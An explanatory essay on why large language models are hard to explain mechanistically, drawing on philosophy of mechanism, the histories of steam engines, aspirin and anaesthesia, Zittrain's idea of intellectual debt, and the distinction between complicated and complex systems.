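# Why modern AI systems strain the expectation that every tool's mechanism can be explained

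## What it means to explain a machine, and how a language model is made

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. The companies know how they train the models but cannot fully explain how a finished model arrives at a particular answer. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by studying the model's internal workings.

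People usually expect that someone understands how a tool works. Sean Trott's *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* gives the example of a toaster oven. Trott does not know exactly how one works, but assumes that "someone, somewhere does". The sociologist Max Weber described an older version of this expectation in a 1917 lecture, part of which now circulates as *The Disenchantment of Modern Life* (2006). Weber said that modern people need not know how the things around them work, but believe that "if one but wished one could learn it at any time". His version is weaker because it requires only that people could learn how a thing works, while Trott's requires that somebody already knows. The difference matters much more for language models than for toasters.

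### What counts as an explanation

People accept many kinds of answers to "how does it work?", and philosophers of science have tried to define what makes one good. Machamer, Darden and Craver's *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. Other philosophers have offered rival definitions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) finds the same four ingredients in the main ones: a behaviour to explain, parts, causes at work among the parts, and organisation. Machines have mechanisms in this sense, and so do natural processes, such as a cell making proteins.

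A mechanistic explanation of a behaviour names the parts, what each part does and how they fit together. In an ordinary door lock, for example, a brass cylinder called the plug sits inside a fixed housing, and turning the plug draws back the bolt. Springs push several pairs of pins, one pin on top of the other, down from the housing into the plug, which stops it from turning. The ridges of the right key lift each pair to the height where the gap between the two pins lines up with the edge of the plug. No pin then crosses that edge, so the plug can turn.

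Each step in this account produces the next. Machamer and colleagues represent a mechanism as A→B→C and hold that the arrows are what explain it, so a missing arrow is a gap in the explanation. They would call "The key goes in, something happens, the bolt moves" a sketch, because the middle step is a black box. The full account is also more useful. If someone files down one ridge of the key, a person who understands the lock can tell which pins will jam it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, count this help with changing and controlling things as an important virtue of mechanistic explanations.

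Every explanation has to stop somewhere. A locksmith explains a lock by its pins and springs and leaves the crystal structure of brass to a metallurgist. Machamer and colleagues call this "bottoming out" and point out that the level at which it happens differs between fields and changes over time. Seventeenth-century natural philosophers were content with pushing, turning and colliding. Chemists and researchers of electricity later added other kinds of activity, such as attraction and bonding. So what people find intelligible depends partly on what their field is used to.

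On the same account, a part's function is its role in the larger mechanism. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping is how it helps get oxygen and nutrients around the body. A small steel spring has one function in a lock and another in a ballpoint pen, so nobody could tell its function by examining the spring alone.

### Three claims in one expectation

The expectation about tools contains three claims, and they can come apart:

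- A mechanism exists: the tool's behaviour comes from organised parts, with no magic in between.
- People can grasp it.
- People have grasped it by the time they rely on the tool.

Weber's sentence covers the existence of a mechanism and people's ability to grasp it. Only Trott's toaster adds that somebody has already done so.

Biology shows that a mechanism can exist, and be within human understanding, before anyone has grasped it. In 1953 cells were making proteins by a definite mechanism that nobody yet understood, though people later did. Machamer and colleagues describe an early attempt to explain it. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow proposed that amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, fit into shaped holes along the DNA helix. James Watson moved the holes to RNA, a related molecule. Each step of the scheme made sense, since differently shaped holes would put the amino acids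 in the right order and neighbouring amino acids would then bond. But the scheme was wrong. DNA differed greatly from species to species while the RNA in question hardly differed at all, so the RNA was unlikely to have holes varied enough to order so many different proteins. Machamer and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make a thing intelligible without being correct. Having a satisfying explanation of a tool is therefore not enough to show that someone has grasped its mechanism.

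### Weights, neurons and training

A language model is a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose design is loosely based on the brain. The network turns the text so far into numbers, passes them through layers of units called neurons, and produces a probability for every possible next token, which may be a whole word or a fragment of one. Each neuron combines its inputs into a single number, its activation. A number called a weight, or parameter, sets how much each input counts. Large models have billions or even trillions of parameters, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*.

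Take one neuron with two inputs. On this occasion the inputs are 2 and 1. The weights are 0.6 and −0.4, and the neuron has a fixed offset, its bias, of −0.1. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds everything up:

2 × 0.6 + 1 × (−0.4) + (−0.1) = 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7

Many networks then apply one more rule, such as replacing a negative result with zero, which leaves 0.7 as it is. Anyone with a calculator can check every step, but, as with the spring, this doesn't show what the 0.7 is for. The same neuron could be part of a network that prices houses or one that looks for tumours, and the sum would be the same. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, observes that single neurons do straightforward arithmetic, but that looking at one in isolation does not make clear what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole network.

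Training sets the weights. They start out random, and a training step on the same neuron shows how they change. Suppose the correct output for these inputs was 1. The loss measures how far off the network was. A simple version is the square of the error, here (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Calculus then gives the direction to move each number to shrink the loss, and how much each one affects it. The first weight affects the loss twice as much as the second because its input is twice as large. A small step in that direction changes the first weight from 0.6 to 0.66, the second from −0.4 to −0.37, and the bias to −0.07. The output becomes 1.32 − 0.37 − 0.07 = 0.88, and the loss falls to about 0.014.

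A person chose the rule for adjusting the weight, but nobody chose the value 0.66, which came from applying the rule to the example.

With a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the correct answer is the word that came next. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. It is about 1.39 if the probability was 0.25, about 0.69 if it was 0.5, and zero if it was 1. Training repeats this prediction trillions of times, according to Quanta Magazine. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. Developers follow this with post-training, in which they use feedback from people, teach the model to follow instructions, and encourage it to work through hard problems step by step.

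Language models are hard to explain even for people who can inspect all their weights, so the problem is separate from secrecy. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of a closed model like the ones behind ChatGPT. As Trott notes, OpenAI's employees presumably can, even if no single employee knows every detail of the training.

### The missing line of code

Ordinary software, by contrast, does what a person programmed it to do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives two examples: a video game character speaks a line of dialogue, and a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver. A developer who wonders why the tip button appears can search the source code for the line that produces it, read the variable's name, and perhaps ask the person who wrote it.

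No such line exists for a model's choice of one word over another. Engineers wrote the code that multiplies and adds, but the same code produces gibberish when it runs on random weights, so whatever makes the answers fluent is in the weights. Rabiza quotes Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the first people to study the insides of neural networks systematically, who says the parameters are in some sense a binary computer program running on a peculiar virtual machine. A binary is the form of a program that the computer executes, and it usually lacks the names and comments that made the source code readable. A neural network's parameters differ from an ordinary binary in that they never had source code.

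Developers cannot fully explain how these models work, but not because they are careless. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Olah points out that no human knows how to directly write a program that classifies images, or one that translates nearly as well as a trained network. Training produces models that can do these tasks without showing us how, and Olah asks how they do these things "that we don't know how to do".

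### Grown more than built

Amodei repeats a saying of Olah's that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener picks the species, waters the plant, and puts up a trellis, which determines roughly where the plant will grow but not its exact shape. AI developers likewise choose the architecture (the network's general layout, usually a variant of the Transformer design), the broad type of data, and the training method. The model's internal mechanisms emerge from these choices, and Amodei calls the resulting lack of understanding of how they work "essentially unprecedented" in the history of technology.

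Trott has mixed feelings about the metaphor. It quickly conveys that people can make a thing without understanding it, but it leaves out what they fail to understand. Trott's own illustration is clearer on this point. In it, engineers train a contraption of cogs and levers to emit particular patterns of exhaust fumes, and are surprised to find that it has also learned to drive. They know what they trained it to do and how, but not why it learned to drive or which cogs steer. Similarly, a language model is trained to predict the next word, and it also becomes sensitive to grammar and to what a character in a story knows.

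The plant comparison also makes models sound harder to observe than they are. Researchers can read the full state of a neural network, change one value, and rerun it from the same starting point, which no botanist can do with the cells of a tomato plant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) also describe networks as grown, but in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* they stress that researchers can measure networks exactly, repeat experiments perfectly, and alter any number at any point in the calculation. Few natural scientists have ever had such access to what they study, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi find it strange that understanding still lags so far behind.

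### Which claims are in dispute

Language models plainly have a mechanism, with no gaps at the level of arithmetic. Its parts are neurons and their connections, its activities are operations such as multiplication and addition, and its organisation comes from the layers. Rabiza traces the whole sequence for an image-recognition network, from an input picture and a set of trained weights to a final list of probabilities, and finds the kind of regularity that philosophers require of a mechanism.

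Some people think this is explanation enough. A reviewer of one of Trott's manuscripts objected that researchers already know, more or less, how these models work. The objection has some merit. If each field may stop at its own level, and a network need not have one true division into parts, as Williams and colleagues argue, then an explanation could arguably stop at the arithmetic.

A model's arithmetic doesn't show what role each part plays. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, grant that one could in principle write out an entire model as one giant mathematical function, but they hold that this description alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. Opening a network isn't enough to see its mechanism, as it would be with a mechanical clock. A list of the position of every atom in a lock would include the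 pins without helping anybody notice them. Williams and colleagues are pluralists about levels, but they still judge a division into parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A list of a model's multiplications offers very little of that to someone who wants to stop it from inventing legal citations. Millière and Buckner seem right about this. The remaining questions are whether people can find a better description and whether they have found one yet.

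Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise, that is, when they handle cases they have not seen before. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if it is true. Researchers have identified some intelligible parts of real models, but that does not guarantee that a whole model can be understood.

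The developers' own account suggests that people came to rely on language models before anyone understood how they work. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that the strategies a model learns in training arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Anthropic was already selling Claude when it wrote this. How much of this gap in understanding researchers have closed since, and whether other tools went into use with gaps as large, are empirical questions.

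Philosophers call this condition opacity, a word that can hide the difference between not knowing yet and never being able to know. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the steps that matter, and *essentially* opaque if no being of that kind could ever know them. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), a post on an academic blog, observes that neither users nor engineers can currently follow the steps behind a model's output in real time. This establishes opacity in the first sense, which further research might remove, but leaves open whether language models are essentially opaque to human beings.

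## Tools that worked before anyone could explain them

Amodei calls the lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". If he is right, people have had good reason to expect that somebody understands every working tool, and language models are the first large exception. Amodei qualifies the claim in a footnote, which lists economies, snowflakes, human evolution and other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. Little on that list is technology, so steam engines, aspirin and anaesthetics are better tests of the claim. People built or sold all of them and relied on them for decades without a full explanation.

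### Steam, 1712 to 1850

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger, set up an engine near Dudley in the English Midlands to pump water out of a coal mine. Steam from a boiler filled a cylinder beneath a piston. A jet of cold water condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The piston pulled down one end of a rocking beam, and the other end lifted the pump rods.

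Newcomen could therefore say what each part did and how the parts fitted together, but he and his customers had no theory of heat. They didn't know what heat was, why burning coal could lift water, or how much water a bushel of coal could lift in the best possible engine.

Engineers improved the engine anyway. Around 1770 John Smeaton built a small test engine, changed one thing at a time, and used the results to get far more work from the same amount of coal. While repairing a model Newcomen engine at the University of Glasgow, James Watt saw that much of the steam was wasted reheating the cylinder after the water jet cooled it. In the design he patented in 1769, the steam condensed in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot.

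The theory started with Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, who published *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* in 1824. Carnot argued that an engine gets work from heat passing from a hot place to a cold one, and that the two temperatures set a limit no design can beat. In modern terms, the largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature),

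with both temperatures counted from absolute zero. For a boiler at 100°C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 20°C (293 kelvin), that is 1 − 293/373, or about 21 per cent. Newcomen's engines turned less than 1 per cent of the coal's energy into useful work. Before Carnot, nobody could have known how much room for improvement was left.

Carnot reached this result while wrongly believing that heat was a fluid that passed through the engine without being used up. In the 1840s James Joule showed that work and heat convert into each other at a fixed rate, and in 1850 Rudolf Clausius reconciled Carnot's limit with this finding. The gap between the working engine and its explanation was 112 years counting to Carnot, or 138 counting to Clausius. By 1850 Britain had thousands of miles of railway.

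### Aspirin, 1899 to 1971

The German company Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, two years after its chemist Felix Hoffmann made the compound in pure form. Doctors knew that it eased pain, brought down fevers and reduced swelling, and that it could upset the stomach. Chemists knew which 21 atoms made up the molecule, but neither they nor the doctors knew how it worked in the body.

The British pharmacologist John Vane discovered how aspirin works in 1971. He suspected that it interfered with prostaglandins, substances that many tissues make and that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. To test this, he added aspirin to ground-up guinea pig lung, which produces prostaglandins when supplied with the right fatty acid. The more aspirin he added, the less prostaglandin formed. His finding linked the drug's main benefits to one cause. It also explained why aspirin can upset the stomach,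 because prostaglandins help protect the stomach lining.

By that count, aspirin went unexplained for 72 years. The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, in *Intellectual Debt* (2019), dates its discovery to 1897 and its explanation to 1995. Both dates for the explanation are defensible. By the mid-1970s biochemists had shown that aspirin attaches a piece of itself to the enzyme that makes prostaglandins, and in 1995 crystallographers published the structure of the enzyme with that piece lodged inside, blocking the way in. A doctor may need to know only that aspirin stops the body making prostaglandins, while a chemist wants to know how. The length of the gap depends on where an explanation may stop, which, as Machamer and colleagues noted, differs between fields.

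Knowing the mechanism let companies design new painkillers. After researchers found a second form of the enzyme, companies developed drugs that blocked it and mostly spared the form that protects the stomach. Merck withdrew one of these drugs, Vioxx, in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

### Anaesthesia, 1846 to the present

On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital while a surgeon removed a tumour from the man's neck. Crawford Long, a doctor in Georgia, had operated with ether in 1842 but had not yet published his results. Within a couple of years surgeons in many countries were using ether or chloroform.

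Doctors learned to control inhaled anaesthetics long before they could explain how they work. In 1847 the London doctor John Snow described the stages patients pass through as they lose consciousness, and he designed an inhaler that regulated the dose. In the 1960s Edmond Eger and colleagues developed a common scale for the strength of these drugs, based on the concentration at which half of patients do not move when the surgeon cuts. An anaesthetist can use that scale without knowing what the drug does to a nerve cell.

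Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that the better a substance dissolves in olive oil, the more potent it is as an anaesthetic. Nerve cells have fatty membranes, so it seemed natural to conclude that anaesthetics dissolve in the membranes and disturb them. Versions of this idea lasted for most of the century. Then in 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also inhibit a firefly enzyme, a protein with no fat in it, at about the concentrations that anaesthetise animals. The olive oil pattern was real, but researchers gave up the membrane explanation and turned to proteins. They have since identified several that play a part in anaesthesia. Propofol, for example, strengthens the effect of a receptor that quietens nerve cells.

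After 180 years of general anaesthesia, researchers still cannot say exactly how the drugs' effects on receptors add up to a loss of consciousness. They know many of the parts involved and some of what each does, but much less about how the parts are organised. Patients are reasonably safe mainly because somebody watches their breathing, pulse and oxygen throughout the operation.

### Intellectual debt

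Zittrain calls using something before understanding how it works "intellectual debt". An excerpt from one of his essays in The Living Library sums it up as "answers first, explanations later". Some explanations come quickly, aspirin's took nearly a century, and some may never come. According to its leaflet, modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, works by an unknown mechanism.

Zittrain doesn't think people should refuse such drugs, but he does think machine learning changes the scale of intellectual debt. The same excerpt describes this debt as once confined to a few fields that can proceed by trial and error, such as medicine. The steam engine suggests it was never quite so confined, but medicine did develop ways of managing it, including clinical trials and regulators. Machine learning can produce unexplained answers in almost any field, including fields that have nothing like a drug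 trial.

One drawback of an unexplained tool is that nobody can tell where it will fail. Zittrain describes how students at MIT changed the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that it looked the same to people, but Google's image classifier labeled it guacamole with complete confidence. The classifier's high accuracy on ordinary photographs had given no warning of this error.

Zittrain also argues that debts compound when people combine unexplained tools. Ten drugs, for example, make 45 possible pairs and 1,013 possible combinations of two or more. Twenty drugs make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. No one can test them all, so doctors discover many bad interactions only after a drug is on sale. Knowing the mechanisms helps narrow the search. Aspirin stops blood platelets from clumping and warfarin reduces the proteins that make blood clot, so a doctor who knows both facts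 can expect bleeding when a patient takes them together.

Zittrain's best-known example of tools interacting badly is from Amazon in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen found two sellers offering a used book about flies for $1.7 million and $2.1 million. Each day one seller set its price at 99.83 per cent of the other's, and the other then set its price at 127.059 per cent of the first's. Together the two rules raised the price by about 27 per cent a round (0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268). At that rate a $100 book would pass $1.7 million in 41 rounds.

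This is a bit odd as an illustration of intellectual debt, though, because neither rule was mysterious. Eisen worked out both with simple arithmetic, and the trouble came from their interaction. The story does show that simple rules made the diagnosis much easier. If each price had come from a large neural network, Eisen could have seen that prices were rising but would have had a much harder time finding out why.

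Zittrain wants society to keep a record, something like a balance sheet, of where people rely on unexplained systems, and to hold copies of important data and algorithms for researchers to study. That would at least show which explanations to look for first. He worries much less about a model that invents pizza recipes than about one that gives medical advice.

### Why people don't notice the gaps

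Given this history, it is strange that people so readily assume somebody understands the tools around them. They may do so partly because they misjudge their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes how the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this in experiments in 2002. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

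Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell. Many were shocked at how little they knew, according to *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009). Rozenblit and Keil called the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor cite an estimate, based on two of the original studies, that the ratings fell by about 0.49 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, roughly 69 per cent of the first ratings would be above the later average.

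In a more recent experiment, reported in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson had university students rate how well they understood twelve devices and explain six of them. The average rating across all twelve dropped from 4.12 to 3.40. Ratings fell even further for the devices students had not explained than for the ones they had, perhaps because failing to explain one device made them doubt what they knew about others. The effect was moderate, since students began near the middle of the scale and ended somewhat below it. They had never claimed to be experts.

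Regression to the mean, a possible objection that Wilson mentions, doesn't seem to explain the drop in ratings. People who happen to give an extreme rating the first time do tend to give a more ordinary one the second time, but that should bring high ratings down and low ratings up, leaving the average about the same. It also wouldn't explain why Rozenblit and Keil found little or no drop when they asked about facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. The drop seems to occur mostly with explanations of how things work.

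According to Ylikoski, Keil suggested several reasons why people overestimate how well they understand things. People rarely have to give explanations, so they seldom find out that they can't. They can see many of the parts of a simple device and mistake what they see for what they know. They also learn what a part is for and assume they understand how it works. Someone who learns that brakes stop a car may feel that they understand brakes, and someone who learns that a language model predicts the next word could easily feel that they understand the model.

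Another cause is that people treat other people's knowledge as partly their own. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), the psychologists Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told participants about natural phenomena they had never heard of, without explaining them. Participants still rated their own understanding higher if they read that scientists understood the phenomenon. Ratings were low in both groups. In the first experiment, with 69 participants, those who read that scientists understood averaged 2.42 out of 7, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Believing That Others Understand Helps Us Feel That We Do, Too*. The effect disappeared if participants read that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. This fits Weber's version of the expectation well, since he said people believe they *could* find out how things work if they wished.

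Relying on experts is usually sensible, and scientists do it too. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* attributes much of science's success to the ways scientists hand explanatory work to one another. Relying on others fails when everyone assumes that somebody else has the explanation and nobody does. A patient in 1900, for example, could reasonably have supposed that some professor knew how ether worked. These experiments make it likely that the expectation about tools rests on this kind of trust, but they don't prove it, because none of them asked people whether they believed an expert understood each device.

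Even when experts exist, they may not be a perfect safeguard. Ylikoski offers the hypothesis that scientists probably overestimate their own understanding too, partly because they have no answer sheet to check against and partly because they must judge work outside their own speciality. Gaviria and Corredor report that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subject, but not how well they could explain everyday things, which gives the hypothesis some support.

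### Parts that nobody chose

Amodei's claim is wrong if it means that the makers of earlier technologies always understood them first. Bayer sold aspirin for 72 years before Vane's experiment helped explain how it works, and hospitals still use anaesthetics that nobody can fully explain.

Earlier tools also worked before anyone could explain them, but in a language model the unexplained part is inside the product, in weights that no one chose. Newcomen chose every part of his engine and knew what it was for. Chemists knew the structures of aspirin and ether but couldn't explain how these molecules affected the human body, which no one designed.

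Breeding is probably the closest precedent. Shepherds produced good herding dogs by breeding from the best ones, without choosing how the dogs' brains were wired. Brewers kept yeast going from batch to batch for centuries before anyone knew it was alive. In both cases people selected for results and got an inner organisation they hadn't planned and couldn't explain. But breeders started with an animal that already worked, whereas AI training starts from random numbers. Whether AI is new in this respect depends partly on whether a sheepdog counts as technology, which we can't settle by looking at the history of engines and drugs.

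This history doesn't show that AI will eventually be explained. Steam engines and aspirin are famous partly because people did eventually explain them, and modafinil may never be explained. The aspirin Vane studied in 1971 was also the same compound that Bayer had sold in 1899, whereas AI companies often replace a model within a year or two. By the time researchers have explained a model, its users may have moved on to another. The work would still be useful if the new model had learned to do things in the same way.

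## Complicated systems and complex systems

John Vane could study aspirin by testing it on ground-up guinea pig lung, without the rest of the animal. Some researchers doubt that anyone can explain a large AI model piece by piece in this way, because they regard it as a complex system, whose behaviour depends so much on interactions between its parts that studying them separately misses it. A complicated system may have just as many parts, but a person can understand them one at a time and then work out how they fit together. If AI models are complex in this sense, time and effort may not be enough to explain them.

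### Weaver's billiard balls

An early version of the distinction comes from Warren Weaver's *Science and Complexity* (1948). Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, imagined balls rolling on a billiard table. Nineteenth-century physicists could predict the path of one ball and, with much more work, of two or three. With ten or fifteen, there was too much calculation to manage. But with millions of balls on a huge table, the problem became easier again, because physicists could use statistics to calculate averages, such as how many balls hit a stretch of rail each second. Weaver called problems of this kind disorganised complexity. Life insurers use the same statistical approach, since they can't tell when any one customer will die but know roughly how many will die each year.

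The statistics work only if the balls move haphazardly. If someone sends them off along parallel paths, they never hit one another, and the usual averages are wrong. Weaver thought many important problems involved numerous factors that fit together in an organised way. His examples of this *organised complexity* include what a gene is, why an evening primrose opens when it does, and what the price of wheat depends on. Such problems have too many factors for the old physics, and averages leave out how those factors fit together. He hoped science would learn to handle them within fifty years, with the help of electronic computers and teams from many fields.

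A neural network starts out disorganised by Weaver's test and becomes organised through training. Mathematicians can say a lot about how a network with random weights behaves on average. Once training has adjusted the weights so that they work together, mathematicians can no longer use averages to explain why the model produced one word rather than another.

### Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) describes a complex system as one with many parts that "interact in a nonsimple way". In his view, the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts and the laws of their interaction, but working out how can be so hard that a scientist has to study the whole anyway. Simon was still hopeful about organised systems because he expected most complex systems to consist of smaller systems, which in turn consist of smaller ones. He explained this structure with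 a story about two watchmakers.

Tempus and Hora both make watches with 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart if he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora puts together assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger assembly, and then joins ten of the larger assemblies into a watch. Finished assemblies hold together, so when he answers the phone he loses only his work on the current assembly.

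Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1 per cent for each part added. Tempus finishes a watch he has started only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000.

Hora has to complete 111 assemblies (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but each needs only ten additions without a call:

0.99^10 ≈ 0.90.

Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. This estimate is too high because it counts only about five additions for each of Hora's attempts, even though the successful ones take ten. An exact calculation gives about 2.3 million additions for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of roughly 2,000. At ten seconds per addition and eight hours a day, Hora would finish a watch in a morning and Tempus would need about 800 days.

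Hora's design also helps anyone who takes the watch apart. In Tempus's watch, any part might affect any other, so there are 499,500 pairs to consider. Each of Hora's 111 assemblies has only 45 pairs, for a total of 4,995, provided that the assemblies affect one another only as wholes. A repairer can find a broken part in at most 30 checks instead of 1,000 by looking for the faulty large assembly, then the faulty small one inside it, and then the part itself.

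Simon illustrates a related point with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who has to get all ten right at once would need about 50 billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. Researchers who study a modular system have a similar advantage, because they can check their account of one module before they understand the others.

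Few real systems divide as cleanly as Hora's watch. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the parts within each module interact strongly but the modules interact only weakly with each other. His example is a well-insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose the two cubicles in one room start at 30°C and 20°C, and the two in the next room start at 14°C and 10°C. After a few hours, both cubicles in the first room are at about 25°C and both in the second are at about 12°C. Over the following days, heat leaks through the thick wall until the whole building is at 18.5°C. During those days, a person with one thermometer per room can work out how the rooms affect each other without knowing anything about the cubicles.

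Simon expected modules in nature because they survive while something larger is still forming. This reasoning doesn't apply well to neural networks, because training never leaves a network half-assembled. All the weights are there from the start, and each step adjusts many of them together. The usual loss function also doesn't reward clear boundaries between modules. In a Transformer, every layer reads from and adds to a shared set of running totals, so the layers are less separated than the rooms in Simon's building.

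Networks may still have modules, and researchers can encourage them to form. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) builds on experiments that penalised long connections during training, which made neurons form clusters that were easier to interpret. The paper distinguishes structural modules, whose members are densely connected to each other, from functional modules, which specialise in a particular job. A densely connected cluster therefore doesn't necessarily have a single function.

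### Jumbo jets, Ferraris and rainforests

Paul Cilliers, a South African philosopher who had worked as an engineer, distinguished the complicated from the complex more sharply in his 1998 book *Complexity and Postmodernism*, and he restates the distinction in *Rules and Complex Systems*. A jumbo jet is complicated because its components have fixed, clearly defined relationships, and engineers can take it apart and put it back together. A complex thing, such as a living creature or a language, consists of many changing, nonlinear interactions, and taking it apart destroys what made it interesting. Complex things also have emergent properties, which Cilliers defines as properties that nobody can predict just by analysing the components. "No one would fly in a jumbo jet with emergent properties," he adds. Human's tribute to Cilliers, *Modesty is a Virtue*, cites his often-quoted remark that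 a jumbo jet is complicated but a mayonnaise is complex.

Snowden and Boone (2007), in *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making*, drew a similar contrast for managers. Their example of a complicated system is a Ferrari, which an expert mechanic can take apart and reassemble unchanged. A rainforest is complex because it keeps changing while people study it, as species die out and farming projects divert its water. They also say that small changes in a complex system can have large effects and that its history can't be reversed. They think people can understand events in such a system only in retrospect, so they advise managers to run small experiments whose failure would do little harm.

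These writers don't all mean the same thing by "complex". A jumbo jet arguably fits Simon's description, since it has many parts that interact in complicated ways. Simon thought modules made such systems easier to understand. In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's *The architecture of complexity*, Cilliers calls this assumption "a little optimistic", because connections that cut across the modules are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. So calling an AI model complex doesn't settle whether anyone can explain it. It is more useful to ask which features of a complex system the model has.

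### Is a language model complex?

Whether an AI system is complicated or complex depends on what people mean by "the model". A frozen model, whose weights no longer change, is a fixed calculation that gives the same probabilities for the same text. During training, a model's weights change at every step. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, over many steps to carry out a task.

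Snowden and Boone call a Ferrari complicated rather than complex because an expert can take it apart and reassemble it unchanged. A frozen model also passes this test, since an engineer can split its file of weights into a thousand pieces, rejoin them, and get exactly the same model. But the test is weak because the engineer learns nothing by doing this. A better test is whether a person can understand the function of each piece separately, and dividing a model into neurons or layers may not separate its functions.

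The interactions in a language model are nonlinear. For example, a neuron might add two inputs, subtract 1, and replace any negative result with zero. With both inputs at 0, it gives 0. Raising either input to 1 still gives 0, but raising both gives 1. A researcher who tested the inputs one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. If the neuron didn't replace negative results with zero, raising either input to 1 would add 1 to the result regardless of the other, and testing them separately would work. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains that such rules let networks learn patterns that a linear model couldn't, so developers can't simply leave the rules out.

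A system can be nonlinear and still be understandable. An ordinary door lock is nonlinear in the same way, because lifting four of its five pairs of pins to the right height does nothing, but lifting the fifth as well lets the plug turn. People understand locks because there are few pins and each has an obvious job. A language model has far more interactions, and nobody has labelled what each one does.

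Feedback is less straightforward. While a typical language model produces one token, numbers pass from the first layer to the last without going back. But the program then adds the token to the text and runs the model again, so each token affects the ones after it. A model that starts by naming the wrong city may go on to describe that city's history. Training has its own feedback loop, in which the model's errors determine how its weights change. An agent has the widest loop, because it can change a file or send an email, and the result then affects what it does next.

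Writing long before ChatGPT, Cilliers thought that large networks with much internal feedback could serve as models of complex systems, but he knew of no practical use for them. The networks people did use had a specific function and clear limits, and he saw no reason why someone couldn't reduce them to a system of rules, though it might be "somewhat tedious". The arithmetic in a language model with fixed weights does follow rules, but as Millière and Buckner argued, writing it all out wouldn't explain much.

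A frozen model doesn't adapt the way a rainforest does. It can pick up a user's made-up word and use it correctly for the rest of a conversation, but only because the word is in the text it receives. Its weights stay the same, and each new conversation starts from the same place. Researchers can therefore rerun it as often as they like, whereas a rainforest's history can't be reversed. A model does change during training, although developers can save copies along the way and return to them. An agent may keep notes between tasks, and the websites and people it deals with also change.

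Language models are also highly sensitive to context. Adding "in French" to a request changes nearly every word of the answer. For a frozen model, all the context is in the input, so a researcher can record it and change one word at a time. With an agent, it is harder to know where the system ends. As Human explains, Cilliers held that the boundaries of a complex system depend partly on where the person studying it draws them. An agent that buys a plane ticket depends on the airline's website, other customers and the bank, which are all outside the model's weights.

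A frozen model is therefore as fixed and repeatable as a machine, but its parts may interact too much for anyone to understand them separately. An agent at work is closer to a rainforest, Snowden and Boone's example of a complex system.

### The case for studying models from the top down

The best-known version of the complexity argument against mechanistic interpretability is AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott. They argue that AI models, like the weather and the brain, have huge numbers of components linked by countless weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't track every air molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott want AI researchers to start from higher-level patterns too. They also argue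 that no short explanation could capture a model that fills terabytes, and that years of mechanistic research have produced very little.

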